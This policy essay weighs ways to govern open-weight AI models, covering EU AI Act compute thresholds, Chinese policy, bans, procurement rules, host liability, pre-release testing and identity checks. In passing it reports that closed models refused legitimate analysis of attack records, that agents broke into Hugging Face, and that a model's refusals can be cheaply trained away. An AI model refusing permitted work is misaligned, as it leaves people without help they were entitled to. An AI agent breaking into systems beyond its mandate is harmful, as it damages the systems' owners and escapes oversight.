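The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used 5.8 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold, although K2.5 scored almost as high as GPT-5. K3 could easily exceed the threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token of text, so a model with K3's 104 billion active parameters would reach 10²⁵ operations after about 16 trillion tokens, and Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion. The Commission can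 also designate a model below the threshold if it is unusually capable, and it may have to do so more often as training becomes more efficient.

Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power in August 2026 to fine model developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw a model. For open weights, such an order would stop the developer's own distribution but wouldn't remove copies that others already have. People who modify a model normally take on the developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the computing that went into the original, and training away a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

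### China encourages releases but keeps its options open

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that governments "from Brussels to Beijing" are promoting more open AI. China has gone furthest. In August 2025 its State Council published a plan to spread AI through the economy. The plan supports open-source communities and encourages universities to give students credit for open-source contributions. China's main rules for generative AI, in force since 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. A company needs official clearance to run a popular chatbot there, but the rules don't treat publishing weights for others to download as a public service.

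Signs of tighter control are faint. Chinese standards officials warned in a September 2025 safety framework that criminals can use open models to train malicious ones. Developers have acted more cautiously in 2026. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, and Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, but these seem to have been the companies' own decisions.

Beijing could stop releases. Since 2020, its list of technologies that require permission to export has included recommendation algorithms, which gave it a say over the sale of TikTok. Adding model weights would be a small legal step. But the government would lose foreign developers who build on Chinese models, so it would probably do this only if it saw the models as a military advantage or a danger at home. Since Chinese developers make nearly all of the strongest open-weight models, this would affect the open-weight share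 more than anything in the American bills.

### Renting from abroad or holding a copy

The Fable 5 suspension gave governments and companies outside the United States a concrete reason to want their own weights, because Washington had singled out foreigners and customers had no warning. Writing for the World Economic Forum, Kostanyan compares closed models to renting and open weights to owning. An article in Just Security argues that most governments will never be able to train a frontier model and that many can't safely depend on somebody else's. If America shut down its own open-weight developers, these governments would build on Chinese models.

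Even when a closed model is available, it can refuse a customer's legitimate request. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face staff asked leading closed models to analyse records of the attack. The models refused because their safeguards treated the work as hacking, so Hugging Face used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead.

Both cases are better reasons to keep a usable copy of an open-weight model than to rely on one every day. Anthropic's customers lost two models, got Fable 5 back in less than three weeks and could use the company's other models throughout. A company that gave up closed models to avoid that risk would use a weaker model all year. It would lose less by using the closed model normally and testing an open-weight one as a backup. If many organisations did this, the number with an open-weight model would rise much faster than open-weight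 models' share of tokens.

A country that owns the weights still depends on whoever makes the chips. A Brazilian bank can download K3 today, but it needs a server with eight of the newest accelerators to run it well, and American chip sales to Brazil now face extra licensing. A country that rents a server abroad, or pays a foreign host by the token, can lose access just as Anthropic's customers did. The weights protect against a cut-off only if the hardware to run them is already in the country. Getting next year's weights will still depend on decisions made in Beijing or California.

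### What bans and purchasing rules could reach

A ban on Chinese models would legally cover copies that American companies have already downloaded. Enforcing it would be hard because outsiders can't tell who trained a model running on a private server. Supporters argue that nobody can fully inspect these models for hidden flaws, and that a ban would give American open-weight developers room to grow. But criminals would ignore the ban, and it would hurt companies that chose Chinese models for their price.

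A ban on Chinese open models could change the American market quickly, and by more than any of the other measures. In Menlo Ventures' September survey, open models had 19% of US companies' tokens, and 89% of the money spent on open models went to Chinese ones. If Chinese models' share of the tokens was similar, a fully effective ban would displace about 17 of those 19 percentage points. Some of that work would move to American open-weight models, but the best of these was about six months behind the frontier at the start of December. Closed developers would gain little revenue directly, because Chinese open models received only about 3.6% of spending, but they would gain more from no longer having to match those models' prices.

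Limits on public purchasing are easier to enforce, because a government can set conditions for its own suppliers. They can cover downloaded copies that agencies and contractors use, and officials consider this approach "slower and more durable" than a ban, according to ChinaTechNews. But contractors may not know which models they are running. VentureBeat found that most companies with open-weight models couldn't say whether any were Chinese. A cautious contractor might remove every open-weight model, including American ones. Public purchasing can also help open weights. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that the government should make safer American open-weight models a national priority, and guaranteed government purchases would be one way to fund them.

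### Liability, testing and identity checks

Hosts are a natural target for liability because they see what customers ask for and can refuse. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls on models, also argues that firms that provide access are often in the best position to act. Host liability would cover weights already released when a company sells access to them, which is how many attackers seem to use them, but not when someone runs a private copy.

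The difficulty is that hosts have thin margins. A host that earns $0.05 per million tokens makes $5 million on 100 trillion tokens a year, so one $10 million judgment would wipe out two years' earnings. Small hosts would leave the market, and the survivors would charge more. Requiring hosts to screen requests and close abusive accounts would keep most of the benefit and cost less than requiring them to guarantee that the model is secure, which no host can honestly do.

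If developers were liable for harm done with their models, a court could make Meta pay for harm done with Muse Spark Open, including copies downloaded years earlier, but it would struggle to collect from a Chinese company with no American assets. Liability could therefore discourage American releases without affecting Chinese ones. But the threat of paying damages would make developers test more carefully, and victims would have somebody to sue.

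Testing before release does nothing about existing copies, but it can find problems while the developer can still fix the model or keep it closed. Amodei would exempt less capable models, which partly answers the complaint that testing favours large companies. Foreign developers are a harder problem. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because it fears them too. Without that cooperation, American tests would delay American open-weight models but not Chinese ones.

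Identity checks could apply to people who download models or to people who rent the hardware to run them. Just Security objects to making developers check everyone who downloads a model, because that would end open access and do little about domestic misuse. Checks by firms that rent out accelerators would not restrict downloads. They would also cover much of the use of weights already released, since few people own a machine that can run the largest models. A criminal who rented a server to run GLM-5.3 would have to give a name that investigators could trace.

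Existing American rules use such checks mainly against foreign developers. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) lets companies sell certain chips to China only if, among other conditions, the buyer screens remote users. The November rule extends checks to overseas data centres. Covering every customer would go much further. Criminals could use stolen identities, and honest customers would lose some privacy. The checks would also miss smaller models as more of them ran well on home computers. But the United States could make such checks a condition of selling the newest chips abroad, so a customer could not avoid them simply by renting in another country.
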